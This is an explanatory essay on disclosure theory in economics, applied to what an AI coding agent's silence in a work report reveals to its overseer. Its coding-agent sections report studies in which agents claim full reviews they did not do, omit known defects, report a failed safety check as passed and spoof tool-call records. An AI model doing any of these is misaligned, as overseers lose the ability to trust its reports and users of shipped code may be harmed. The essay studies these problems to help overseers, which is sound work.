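# Disclosure models with uncertain evidence and what an AI system's silence shows

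## Why silence can count as bad news

Disclosure theory, a branch of information economics, studies what people reveal when they have information that others want, can prove it, and are free to stay silent. Someone selling a used car is in this position, and so is a job applicant deciding whether to show a transcript. The best-known result is that silence should not help them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each showed that, under certain conditions, a buyer should infer the worst from a seller's silence, and a seller who foresees this will disclose everything.

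The result is now useful outside markets, because AI systems write reports on their own work and people act on those reports. When a report omits something, the reader has to decide what the omission means. "Silence" here means any such omission, however long the rest of the report is.

### A game with five quality levels

The *sender* may hold evidence about something, which economists call the state, and the *receiver* sees only what the sender reports. Here the state is a quality level from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with all five equally likely. The sender observes the level, then either proves it or stays silent. The receiver then gives a rating and wants it to be accurate, so the rating after any report equals the average level of the senders who would have made that report. The sender wants only a high rating.

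The evidence is *hard*, meaning the sender can show it or withhold it but cannot fake it. A sender at level 2 can prove that its level is 2 or say nothing, but it cannot prove that its level is 4.

The *value of silence* is the receiver's average estimate after hearing nothing. If the receiver first assumes that silence carries no information, this value is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3. Senders at levels 4 and 5 then do better by disclosing, while a sender at level 3 gets 3 either way. But the receiver can work this out too, and infers that a silent sender must be at level 1, 2 or 3. The value of silence falls to 2, so a sender at level 3 now does better by disclosing.

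| Levels that might still be silent | Value of silence | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end, only a sender at level 1 has no reason to disclose. It gets 1 whether it discloses or stays silent, and the receiver rates it correctly in both cases. Economists call this chain of inferences *unraveling*. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labor markets. The rows of the table are steps in reasoning that both parties can do beforehand, and the sender decides only once.

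A quicker proof shows that no other outcome is possible. If several levels stayed silent together, the receiver would rate them all at their average, which is below the highest level in the group. That level would gain by showing its evidence, so no more than one level can stay silent. It has to be level 1, because if silence were rated above 1, level 1 would want to stay silent too. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the same proof for a continuous scale, using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclosed, the silent ones would average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 would then prefer to disclose, which would lower the average of the silent to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0.

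The starting odds don't matter. Suppose that 90% of senders are at level 5 and the other four levels share the remaining 10% equally. The value of silence starts at 4.75, but level 5 senders still gain by disclosing. Once they do, the value of silence drops to 2.5, and it then falls step by step to 1 as before. Pointing out that most senders are good therefore doesn't defend a silent one if the good senders could have proved their level.

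### Grossman's apples and Milgrom's salesman

Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose information, beyond forbidding them to lie. The answer seemed fairly obvious when many sellers compete, since good ones would hurry to set themselves apart. Grossman therefore studied a harder case, a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once. The monopolist sells boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. It may label a box with the exact number, leave it blank, or print something true but vague, such as "at least six apples".

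A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take a blank label to mean the box is empty. A vague label is a kind of partial silence, and buyers assume the worst value it allows. They infer this from the seller's motives, so they need no past experience with the seller. If the argument carried over to AI systems, it would apply to a newly released model with no track record. Grossman adds the condition that buyers also "know that the seller knows" how many apples are in the box.

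In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport any. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every *sequential equilibrium*, a solution in which the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, including one that nobody expected. Without that requirement, the game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. Milgrom set this equilibrium aside as unnatural, arguing that no real buyer would ignore precise information. He calls the buyer's attitude in the remaining equilibria "extreme skepticism".

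A second result in the same paper is closer to how people read summaries. Here the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In the equilibrium Milgrom constructs, the salesman reports as many of the most favorable observations as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one reported. Silence about any single item is still unfavorable, but much less so, because a short report has to leave most things out.

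### A coding agent's clean report

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its payment system from an old programming language to a new one. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through long tasks largely on its own. The agent delivers the new code with a report that lists the modules it translated and the tests it ran but mentions no defects. An engineer then has to decide whether to put the code into service.

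The agent is the sender and the engineer, or overseer, is the receiver. The state is how faithfully the new code handles payments, from level 1, where some customers pay twice, to level 5, where every transaction comes out as before. The evidence is whatever the agent found while working, such as a failing test, an error in a log, or a comparison of old and new outputs on last month's transactions. The rating is the overseer's estimate of the code's quality, which determines whether the code ships, gets further review or is sent back.

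Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so they often rely on its report as the main account of what it did. In the disclosure game, whatever the sender shows is true, but an agent's report may be false. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different repository from the one the requested update drew on.

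Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, one of them a release check on a payments service. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They admitted the gap in 19.6% of those incomplete runs, left it unmentioned without claiming full coverage in 27.5%, and claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Only the 27.5% count as silence in the sense of the game. The 52.8% contain false claims, which the rules of the game forbid.

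A test that the overseer can rerun counts as hard evidence, as does a log that the agent cannot edit, but a sentence in the agent's report does not. The log must be protected from editing because agents may falsify records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of spoofed tool calls, which are faked records of actions.

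The five levels also hide an asymmetry in the case, since one failing test proves a defect but no single test proves that there are none. An agent at level 5 could replay old transactions through the new code and show that the results match, but that takes much more work than writing "all tests pass". This matters for unraveling, which starts with the best senders setting themselves apart, because here those senders have the hardest claim to prove.

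The disclosure game fits AI agents least well on motive. In the game, the sender discloses because it foresees the receiver's suspicion. A human employee with a salary to protect has some reason to look ahead like this. An agent has no salary, and training shaped its reporting habits before the overseer opened the file. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scored the agent's attempts, and training strengthened whatever scored well. Smyth and colleagues suggest that an agent may score lower for admitting partial coverage than for claiming completeness, in which case training penalizes disclosure. They did not test whether this causes the behavior they measured, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

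If that is right, skepticism changes what an agent reports only if graders apply it while the agent is learning. If graders took silence at face value, the agent learned that silence is safe, and an overseer who doubts the final report is too late to change what it says. The overseer may even misjudge the code. If an agent stays silent about good and bad results alike, its silence is worth 3 on the five-level scale, and an overseer who rates it at 1 has rated it too low. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to AI outputs, finds a related pressure on the companies that build these systems, which can win more use through flattery and cues of trustworthiness than through outputs that users can easily check.

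Four terms help distinguish the possible reasons for a system's silence. *Possession* means that the evidence is in the system's working context, the text available to it as it works, or that someone could recover it from the system's internal states. *Reportability* means that the system can state the evidence when asked, provided it has no reason to hide it. *Withholding* is staying silent on purpose because disclosure would lower the receiver's estimate. *Non-strategic omission* is leaving evidence out for any other reason, such as losing track of an early test result during a long task or judging it too minor to mention.

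Data can help distinguish an agent that lacked evidence from one that had it and stayed silent. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had entered their context, but 1.8% of the time otherwise. In the second case, silence mostly meant that the agent lacked some or all of the evidence. In a test run from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, the agent identified a defect, left it unfixed, and filed a final report that cited passing tests but omitted the defect. The agent clearly had the evidence, but the omission alone does not establish why it left the defect out. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives a plainer example, in which an agent judges that a required safety check failed but reports that it passed. That is a lie regardless of how silence is interpreted.

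### What the argument assumes

Unraveling happens only if seven conditions all hold. Each is open to doubt for an AI system, and an overseer has to question them at different steps.

| Assumption | Step that questions it |
|---|---|
| The sender has evidence | Checking possession |
| The sender knows that it has evidence | Checking reportability |
| The sender can prove its evidence at no cost | Changing the rules of reporting |
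| The sender always prefers a higher rating | Telling withholding from failure to report |
| The sender chooses its silence | Allowing for omissions that are not deliberate |
| The receiver draws the inference | Updating on a silent report |
| The receiver knows that the sender has evidence | Calculating the value of silence when the sender may have none |

Dranove and Jin list more conditions for product markets, and two of them also matter here: quality must lie on a single scale, and the receiver must know how common each quality level is. A payment system that runs faster than the old one but occasionally rounds a refund wrongly has no obvious place on a single scale.

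Relaxing some of these assumptions weakens the result without overturning it. Suppose providing proof lowers the sender's payoff by 1.2 rating points. Level 5 still discloses, since 3.8 beats 3. Level 4 would net only 2.8, so it stays silent at first, but once level 5 discloses, silence is worth only 2.5 and level 4 discloses too. Level 3 would net 1.8 against a silence now worth 2, so disclosure stops there. Silence is still bad news, but it now indicates a level from 1 to 3 rather than the lowest level. Dranove and Jin see this pattern in hospitals, where highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings and average ones stay quiet.

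In other cases, silence is not bad news at all. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist incumbent who learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voters better, when both are equally likely. Voters elect the better challenger if they learn which one it is, and otherwise keep the incumbent. The incumbent therefore wants to stay silent in either case, so silence gives voters no good reason to favor either challenger. The game has other equilibria, in which voters read silence as favoring one side, but Gieczewski and Titova reject these because the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet in both cases. Similarly, if an AI system had learned to keep its reports short whatever it found, readers could infer little from its silence.

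Unraveling can also fail because of the receiver. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until a regulation required it, and that unraveling may stall when buyers pay no attention or guess naively about what sellers leave out. Experiments on how people interpret silence are relevant to how much to trust an overseer's first impression.

The remaining assumption is that the receiver knows the sender has evidence. Milgrom conceded that the persuasion game takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of observations random and impossible to verify, but did not explore the idea. An overseer who receives a clean report from a coding agent is in that situation, because the overseer can't tell whether the agent found no defects or hid one it found.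 In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed a version of this problem and showed that silence is weaker evidence of bad news when the sender may have nothing to disclose.

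## Calculating what silence means when the sender may have no evidence

A company manager usually has a forecast of next year's earnings, and releasing it would move the share price without changing what the company goes on to earn. By the unraveling argument, every manager should release the forecast, yet many don't. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. Later models took up the theory that investors cannot tell a manager with no forecast from a manager with a bad one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this idea mathematically, and we derive its equation for who stays silent below.

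In the model, the sender has no evidence with probability q. Otherwise it knows the state and can prove it at no cost. The argument depends on a sender with no evidence being unable to prove that it has none. If it could prove this, it would, and silence would again indicate the worst level. A coding agent that never compared the old and new payment outputs can write "I ran no comparison", but so can an agent that ran one and found mismatches, so the statement is no more informative than silence. Smith points out that the same mathematics covers a sender who has information but no credible way to convey it, so q is best understood as the probability that the sender has nothing it could disclose.

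The model also assumes that the receiver knows q. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, complain that Dye never explained how investors would have learned it. (Anyone who looks up these sources should check the letters. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski use q for the chance that the manager *does* have information, and Smith writes p for what is q here.)

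### The five levels again

Suppose q is 0.25 and the five quality levels are equally likely, as before. Out of 100 senders, 25 have no evidence and 75 have proof of their level, with 15 at each level. The 25 without evidence always stay silent, and their average level is 3.

| Levels that informed senders keep quiet about | Value of silence | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
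| 1, 2, 3 | 2.36 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 2.18 | none |

In the last row, the receiver's estimate is (25 × 3 + 15 × 1 + 15 × 2) / 55 = 2.18. An informed sender at level 2 gets 2 by disclosing and 2.18 by saying nothing, so it says nothing and the chain stops. Of the 55 silent senders, 30 are withholding evidence.

Making q smaller does not restore full disclosure. If every informed sender disclosed, as Smith argues, only senders with no evidence would be silent, and the receiver would have to rate silence at the average, 3. A sender at level 1 would then gain by staying silent. This holds whether q is one in four or one in a million, though when q is tiny, very few senders can profit.

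The starting odds now matter a great deal, though they made no difference when every sender had evidence. In the earlier case, where 90% of senders are at level 5, silence was worth 1. With q at 0.25, it is worth 4.23, and informed senders at levels 1 to 4 all stay silent, because even a level 4 sender does better that way than by proving its level. One can now reasonably defend a silent sender by pointing out that most senders are good, since a good sender may have had no way to prove it.

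### Finding the threshold

The general case applies the same reasoning to a continuous state, x. Let E[x] be the average of x and F(t) the probability that x is below t.

An informed sender gets x if it discloses and the value of silence if it doesn't. The value of silence doesn't depend on x, so if disclosing is better than silence at one value of x, it is also better at every higher value. There is therefore a single *disclosure threshold* t, and informed senders disclose when x is above t and withhold when x is below it.

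The receiver faces two groups of silent senders. Those with nothing make up a fraction q of all senders and average E[x]. Those withholding make up a fraction (1 − q)F(t) and average m(t), the mean of the values below t. By Bayes' rule, the value of silence is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

value of silence = (q × E[x] + (1 − q) × F(t) × m(t)) / (q + (1 − q) × F(t))

A sender exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so the value of silence must equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

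q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q) × F(t) × (t − m(t))

The product F(t) × (t − m(t)) is the average amount by which x falls short of t, counting zero whenever x is above it. Integration by parts turns it into the area under F up to t, which gives the form in Jung and Kwon:

q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q) × (integral of F up to t)

At the threshold, the sender's gain from silence, on the left, equals its loss, on the right. The gain comes from being grouped with senders who have no evidence and are better than it on average. The loss comes from being grouped with informed senders who are worse.

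There is only one such threshold. As t rises from its lowest possible value, the left side falls from a positive number to zero at the mean, while the right side rises from zero. The two sides therefore cross once, below the mean, so silence is always at least slightly bad news in this model. A larger q increases the left side and moves the crossing up, so a larger share of informed senders withhold their evidence.

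Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, prove that the equilibrium is unique with almost no algebra. The receiver's ratings are right on average, so the average rating across all senders must equal E[x] in any equilibrium. Suppose there were two equilibria and silence earned a higher rating in one of them. Senders with no evidence would get a higher rating there, and informed senders would get at least as high a rating, since each chooses the better of disclosure and silence. The average rating would then be higher in that equilibrium, which is impossible because it must equal E[x] in both.

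Unlike the derivation above, this proof allows the chance of having no evidence to vary with quality. It probably does vary for a coding agent, because level 5 has the hardest claim to prove. Suppose the chance is 10% at levels 1 and 2 and 40% at levels 3, 4 and 5, which averages 28%. Informed senders at levels 1 and 2 withhold, and silence is worth 2.44. If the chance were 28% at every level, the same senders would withhold, but silence would be worth only 2.24. A receiver who uses the average q for every level therefore undervalues silence when good senders are more likely to lack proof, and overvalues it when bad senders are.

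### When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1

The equation has a tidy solution when x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean is then 0.5, F(x) is just x, and the area under F up to t is t²/2, so

q(0.5 − t) = (1 − q)t²/2

Doubling both sides and collecting terms gives t² = q(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives

t = √q / (1 + √q)

The fraction of senders who stay silent is q + (1 − q)t, which simplifies to √q. A fraction q of all senders have no evidence, so they account for q/√q = √q of the silences. The remaining 1 − √q of silences come from senders who are withholding evidence.

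| Chance of having nothing (q) | Threshold, and value of silence | Senders who are silent | Silences that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 0.167 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |

In the top row, a 1% chance of having no evidence lets the worst 9% of informed senders hide. Out of 10,000 senders, 100 have no evidence and 9,900 are informed, and 900 of the informed ones withhold what they have. A receiver who hears nothing and assumes the sender had no evidence is therefore wrong nine times out of ten. In Dye's model, when q is small, most silent senders are withholding evidence. The rating after silence is 0.091, far below the average of 0.5 and not far above the zero that unraveling would give.

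At the bottom of the table, where q is 0.5, silence lowers the sender's rating only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.414, and most silent senders have no evidence. An AI system may often be nearer this end. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left files unopened, so q may be substantial for a defect in one particular file.

Because of the square root, it is hard to eliminate withholding by making senders better informed. Cutting q from 4% to 1% removes three quarters of the senders with no evidence but only halves the number of silences. For only the worst 1% of informed senders to withhold, q would have to be about one in 10,000.

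The percentages in the table hold for any range of evenly spread quality, since only the ratings need rescaling. Smith proves the equivalent for the normal distribution, where the probability of disclosure depends on neither the mean nor the spread. Raising everyone's quality raises the threshold by the same amount. Widening the spread makes the bad outcomes that silence may hide worse, which lowers the threshold just enough to keep the disclosure rate unchanged. Smith uses this result to criticize empirical work that expects more profitable firms to disclose more. In the model, a firm that investors already know is profitable has no extra reason to disclose. Likewise, if overseers already know that one coding agent writes better code than another, the better agent should stay silent just as often, unless the two also differ in how often they have evidence.

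### The lowest value silence can have

Suppose someone other than the sender fixed the threshold, and informed senders had to follow it. For quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and q at 0.25, silence would be worth the following amounts:

| Imposed threshold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of silence | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.333 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

The expected value given silence is 0.5 when the threshold is 0, because every informed sender discloses and silence shows only that the sender has no evidence. It is also 0.5 when the threshold is 1, because nobody discloses and silence carries no information. It is lower at thresholds in between and reaches its minimum at the equilibrium threshold, 0.333.

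Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer established this property, now known as the *minimum principle*, in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (2011). Raising the threshold slightly adds senders at the threshold to the silent group. These senders lower the group's average if the threshold is below it and raise the average if the threshold is above it. The average is therefore lowest when it equals the threshold, which is also the indifference condition.

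So a sender that tries to protect its own rating leads others to interpret its silence as unfavorably as the situation allows. It would be rated higher when silent if it could commit beforehand to a different rule.

The principle extends beyond thresholds, so it is also useful to an overseer who doesn't know what rule an AI agent follows. The agent might withhold findings at random, or withhold good and bad ones alike. Whatever it withholds, the expected value given silence cannot be lower than the equilibrium value, because no other selection of withheld evidence gives a lower average. The overseer can treat the equilibrium value as a floor, but calculating it correctly requires an accurate q. If the overseer puts q at 0.25 when it is really 0.04, they will calculate a floor of 0.333 instead of 0.167.

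### Having nothing as an infinite cost

Economists have long explained why some senders stay silent in two ways. One is that disclosure is costly, as in the earlier example where proof cost 1.2 rating points. The other, from Dye, is that the sender may have no evidence. Bertomeu and colleagues treat both as cases of a single model, in which each sender knows its disclosure cost c but the receiver doesn't. A sender discloses if x − c is at least the value of silence, which is the average x among those who don't disclose.

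If the disclosure cost c is always zero, everyone discloses. If c is the same positive number for every sender, the result is the costly-disclosure model. Dye's model is the case where c is either zero or infinite. A sender with no evidence behaves exactly like a sender whose cost of disclosing exceeds the benefit of any rating, and because the cost is private, the receiver cannot tell which senders have an infinite cost.

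The two frictions can also occur together, which leads to more withholding than either causes alone. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 4% chance of having no evidence makes informed senders withhold when quality is below 0.167, and a disclosure cost of 0.1 alone makes them withhold below 0.2. With both, the threshold rises to 0.289, according to an extended version of Jung and Kwon's equation given by Bertomeu and colleagues. An agent that occasionally has no evidence, and has to do some extra work to present the evidence it has, will therefore leave out quite a lot.

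Bertomeu and colleagues prove that when the worst possible state is set at zero, full disclosure, the result of unraveling, can be an equilibrium only if no sender's cost of disclosing exceeds its value. If the cost is infinite with any probability q above zero, this condition fails and full disclosure can't be an equilibrium. A fixed cost also breaks the condition, because it exceeds the value of the worst senders.

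The condition can hold when the cost of proof falls with quality. Suppose a sender must pay 30% of a value to prove it. The best sender pays the most, but nobody hides, because any silent group would include senders who would gain by paying. The coding agent is in a similar position, since proving a defect takes less effort than proving that code is flawless. If the effort of proving good code were the only obstacle, it would not necessarily protect an agent that kept quiet about defects.

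If the cost rises to 60% of x, there are two equilibria. In one, everyone discloses and the receiver assumes the worst of a silent sender. In the other, everyone stays silent, so silence is worth 0.5 and even the best sender, who would net 0.4 from disclosing, prefers it. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the silent equilibrium is more plausible. Senders could ask the receiver to interpret silence generously, and the request would be credible because exactly the senders who gain from it would make it. They call this a "maximum" principle because it selects the equilibrium where silence is worth most. It doesn't conflict with the minimum principle, which compares possible thresholds rather than equilibria, and Dye's model has only one equilibrium.

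Bertomeu and colleagues also find a stranger route to full disclosure, which works even when senders may have no evidence: senders can publicly burn money. In the evenly spread case, a sender with no evidence burns 0.5, the receiver rates anyone who burned that much at 0.5, and anyone who is silent without burning anything is rated zero. An informed sender at 0.3 discloses, because disclosing yields 0.3 and either alternative yields a net of zero. Burning money provides the proof of ignorance that Dye's senders lacked, but it wipes out everything that senders without evidence would have gained. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that senders would naturally settle on this arrangement, and it is even harder to imagine for a coding agent, which has no money of its own to burn.

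Severe downside risk can also make every sender disclose despite a fixed cost. In one example, very bad outcomes are common enough that, however bad a sender's news is, senders with worse news are worth 1 less on average. Any sender will then pay up to 1 to avoid being grouped with them, so if disclosure costs less than 1, nobody stays silent. This result doesn't carry over to Dye's model, so it doesn't show that high stakes make an AI system's silence damning. In Dye's model, some senders have no evidence, which keeps up the value of silence and lets informed senders with the worst news hide among them.

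### Several pieces of evidence

So far, the sender's evidence has been a single item that fully reveals the state, so the receiver has to be skeptical only about silence. Most reports include many items and leave out others. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) models this kind of disclosure, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) restates the model. A firm runs several independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. The manager learns each outcome with probability θ and has hard evidence of each one learned.

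Disclosing everything is not an equilibrium. If investors expected it, they would treat an unmentioned project as unresolved, and the manager could raise the share price by leaving out the failures. Shin focuses instead on what he calls the "sanitization strategy", in which the manager reports every success and no failures. Investors who expect this put the chance that an unmentioned project succeeded at

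(r − θr) / (1 − θr)

Suppose a coding agent translates ten modules, each with a 90% chance of being faithful to the original, and has an 80% chance of learning whether any given module is faithful. It reports seven modules as checked and correct, with evidence, and leaves out three. If the agent sanitizes its report by omitting the bad results it finds, each missing module has a 0.18/0.28, or 64%, chance of being faithful, and the chance that all three are faithful is 27%. An overseer who treated the omissions as uninformative would put that chance at 73%.

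A report with fewer successes also leaves the overseer more uncertain. If the agent had reported only four modules, the overseer would expect a worse result overall, and the variance in the number of faithful modules would be twice as large. The same intuition underlies Shin's prediction that financial returns vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one. Shin calls the sanitization strategy a caricature and notes that the model also has more complicated equilibria.

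Skepticism can also apply to a vague item that the sender does report. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), works through an older model of Shin's in which a firm has six possible values and its manager may learn lower and upper limits on the true one. The manager reports the best lower limit it knows and hides the upper limits. Suppose the six values are equally likely, the manager learns each limit with probability one half, and it reports "at least 3". Taken at face value, the report implies an average of 4.5. But a manager whose firm was worth 5 or 6 would often have known a higher limit and reported that instead. This raises the chance that the value is exactly 3 from 25% to 53% and lowers the average to 3.73. If the manager always knew every limit, the average would fall to 3, the reported minimum, which matches Grossman's conclusion about the box labeled "at least six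 apples".

Pae (2005), in *Selective disclosures in the presence of uncertainty about information endowment*, considered a sender who may receive up to two signals in a single period. A receiver who sees one signal has to judge whether the sender received a second and withheld it. That judgment can depend on when the first signal appeared.

### Early and late disclosures

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) adds a second period to this problem. Each of two signals about the state may arrive in the first period, in the second, or not at all. The sender can disclose what it has in either period, and wants high ratings in both.

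A sender that discloses one signal early and then nothing more looks worse as time passes, because the other signal has had more time to arrive. The same happens with a single signal. If an agent has an even chance of finding the evidence each day, its chance of having nothing is 0.5 after one day and 0.25 after two. In the evenly spread case, the value inferred from silence falls from 0.414 to 0.333. A clean report should therefore worry an overseer more after a long investigation than after a short one, if the agent could have proved good results and had a reason to.

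Their main result concerns two senders who have each disclosed the same single signal by the end, one early and the other late. In equilibrium, the receiver rates the late sender higher, even though the arrival time of the signals has nothing to do with quality. This is counterintuitive because the early sender came forward quickly, which seems like a reason to trust it more.

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) explain why in a draft of the same paper. The sender has disclosed one signal, A, and the receiver wants to know whether the sender is hiding the other, B. The date of A's disclosure makes no difference if B never arrived or arrived only in the second period, but it matters if the sender had B from the start. In that case, if A is disclosed late, the sender may also have received it late and had only B until then. The sender would have disclosed B during that time if B had been good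 enough to disclose alone. A late disclosure of A therefore rules out some middling values of B that an early one would have left open.

Ruling these values out raises the receiver's estimate of B. Only the worst values remain if the sender has B, but it also becomes less likely that the sender has B at all, and this second effect is always stronger. The values ruled out were below the average for undisclosed signals, since the sender would otherwise have disclosed them by the end, and removing below-average values raises an average. The table of imposed thresholds shows the same effect. When the silent group includes informed senders with values up to 0.333, silence is worth 0.333. Removing those between 0.2 and 0.333 raises it to 0.35.

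Senders therefore have some reason to wait. A sender that holds A back can also show only B if B turns out to be much better, but it has to accept a lower rating in the first period. An overseer who reads only an agent's final report does not penalize waiting in this way. The result also concerns favorable evidence, so it gives no reason to be lenient toward an agent that mentions a failing test on the last day.

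Outside news can also affect when a sender discloses. Acharya and colleagues show that bad market news can prompt firms to release information at once, while good news slows them down. Suppose silence is worth 0.33 and a sender has evidence worth 0.3. If outside news lowers the value of silence to 0.25, the sender gains by disclosing. Jung and Kwon had noticed that when managers respond to bad news by showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding information. Suppose customers complain of double charges, and the coding agent then produces a week-old log showing that only three accounts were affected. The log is reassuring about the payments, but its date shows that the agent had the evidence when it filed its clean report.

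## Allowing for omissions that are not deliberate

In Dye's model, a silent sender either has no evidence or has decided to hide it. Real reports also leave things out by accident. A tool may cut an error log short before the agent reads the end, or an agent writing up a ten-hour task may forget a test it ran in the first hour. How much these accidents should change an overseer's reading of silence depends on whether they leave out bad news more often than good news.

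### Evidence that goes missing at random

Take the case where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let f be the share of evidence that never reaches the report, whatever its content. A sender whose evidence went missing looks just like a sender who never had any. Both groups average 0.5, so the receiver can treat them as one, and the chance of having nothing to disclose rises from q to

q + (1 − q)f

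The formula for the threshold, √q / (1 + √q), still holds with this larger number in place of q.

If q is 0.01 and f is 0.24, the larger number is 0.2476. Out of 10,000 senders, the silent ones are then as follows:

| | Nothing goes missing | 24% goes missing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Never had evidence | 100 | 100 |
| Evidence went missing | 0 | 2,376 |
| Withholding | 900 | 2,500 |
| All silent senders | 1,000 | 4,976 |
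| Threshold, and value of silence | 0.091 | 0.332 |

The accidents add 2,376 silent senders, but they also raise the number who withhold on purpose from 900 to 2,500. Without accidents, a sender with evidence worth 0.2 disclosed it, because silence was worth only 0.091. With them, that sender can stay silent, pass for a forgetful one and get 0.332. Accidental omissions therefore make deliberate ones more attractive, and the withholders gain at the expense of senders whose good evidence went missing, since a forgetful sender with evidence worth 0.9 also gets 0.332.

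Making sure the agent had the evidence doesn't solve this problem. If q is zero but 1% of evidence goes missing on its way into the report, the threshold is 0.091, the same as if 1% of senders had no evidence. Small losses at separate stages also add up. An agent might overlook 10% of what it comes across, lose 10% of the rest from its working context, and leave 10% of what remains out of its summary. If these losses are random, 27% of the evidence never reaches the overseer and the threshold is 0.34.

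An overseer who ignores accidents will judge silence much too harshly. Suppose the overseer in the table doesn't know about the missing 24% and still rates silence at 0.091. Informed senders above 0.091 then disclose if they can, so accidents account for most of the silence, and the silent senders actually average 0.40.

American civil courts have a rule for a similar problem, when a party to a lawsuit has lost electronic records it should have kept. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* reproduces the drafting committee's 2006 acknowledgment that ordinary computer use deletes information for reasons unrelated to any lawsuit. Under the 2015 text, which e-Discovery Team reprints, a court may presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. Otherwise, it may do no more than repair the harm. According to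 *Amended Rule 37(e)*, this change overruled *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge*, an appeals court decision that had allowed the presumption for negligence. The legal software company Logikcull, in *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*, quotes the committee's reasoning that even gross negligence "does not logically support" the inference.

The committee is right about losses unrelated to content, because the missing evidence averages 0.5. But the rule requires the court to separate accidents from withholding, and an overseer usually can't. If the overseer in the table could identify every accident, perhaps from a log, the value of the remaining silences would fall to 0.10, and only 773 senders would withhold. Courts can also judge intent indirectly. The article *Rule 37(e)* suggests that a court may infer intent when a party knew of a separate duty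 to keep the records and customarily honored it. The table supports this reasoning. When senders never lose evidence by accident, 90% of silences are withholding, compared with 50% when they lose 24% of their evidence.

### When most senders report everything

Many senders may never hide anything, even when doing so would help them. Let s be the share of informed senders who withhold evidence when that raises their rating, and assume the others disclose whatever they have. For an AI system, s could be the share of runs in which a single model behaves strategically.

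At any given threshold, only a share s of the informed senders below it now withhold, so the equation for the threshold becomes

q(1/2 − t) = (1 − q)s t²/2

The receiver can also find the threshold more quickly by leaving out informed senders who always disclose, since they are never silent, and using the basic formula with q / (q + (1 − q)s) in place of q. When q is 0.25 and s is 0.2, this expression equals 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and the threshold is 0.44.

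| Share who withhold when it pays (s) | Threshold, and value of silence | Withholding, per 1,000 senders | Silences that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.387 | 145 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.442 | 66 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.483 | 18 | 7% |

As strategic senders become rarer, silence becomes weaker evidence of a bad finding, so each strategic sender can withhold more. At s = 1, a strategic sender withholds the worst third of what it might find, and at s = 0.2, it withholds the worst 44%. The average squared error of the overseer's ratings still falls by about 30%, because fewer senders are strategic. The value of silence rises proportionally more when nearly every sender has evidence. With q at 0.01, cutting s from 1 to 0.2 doubles it, from 0.091 to 0.18.

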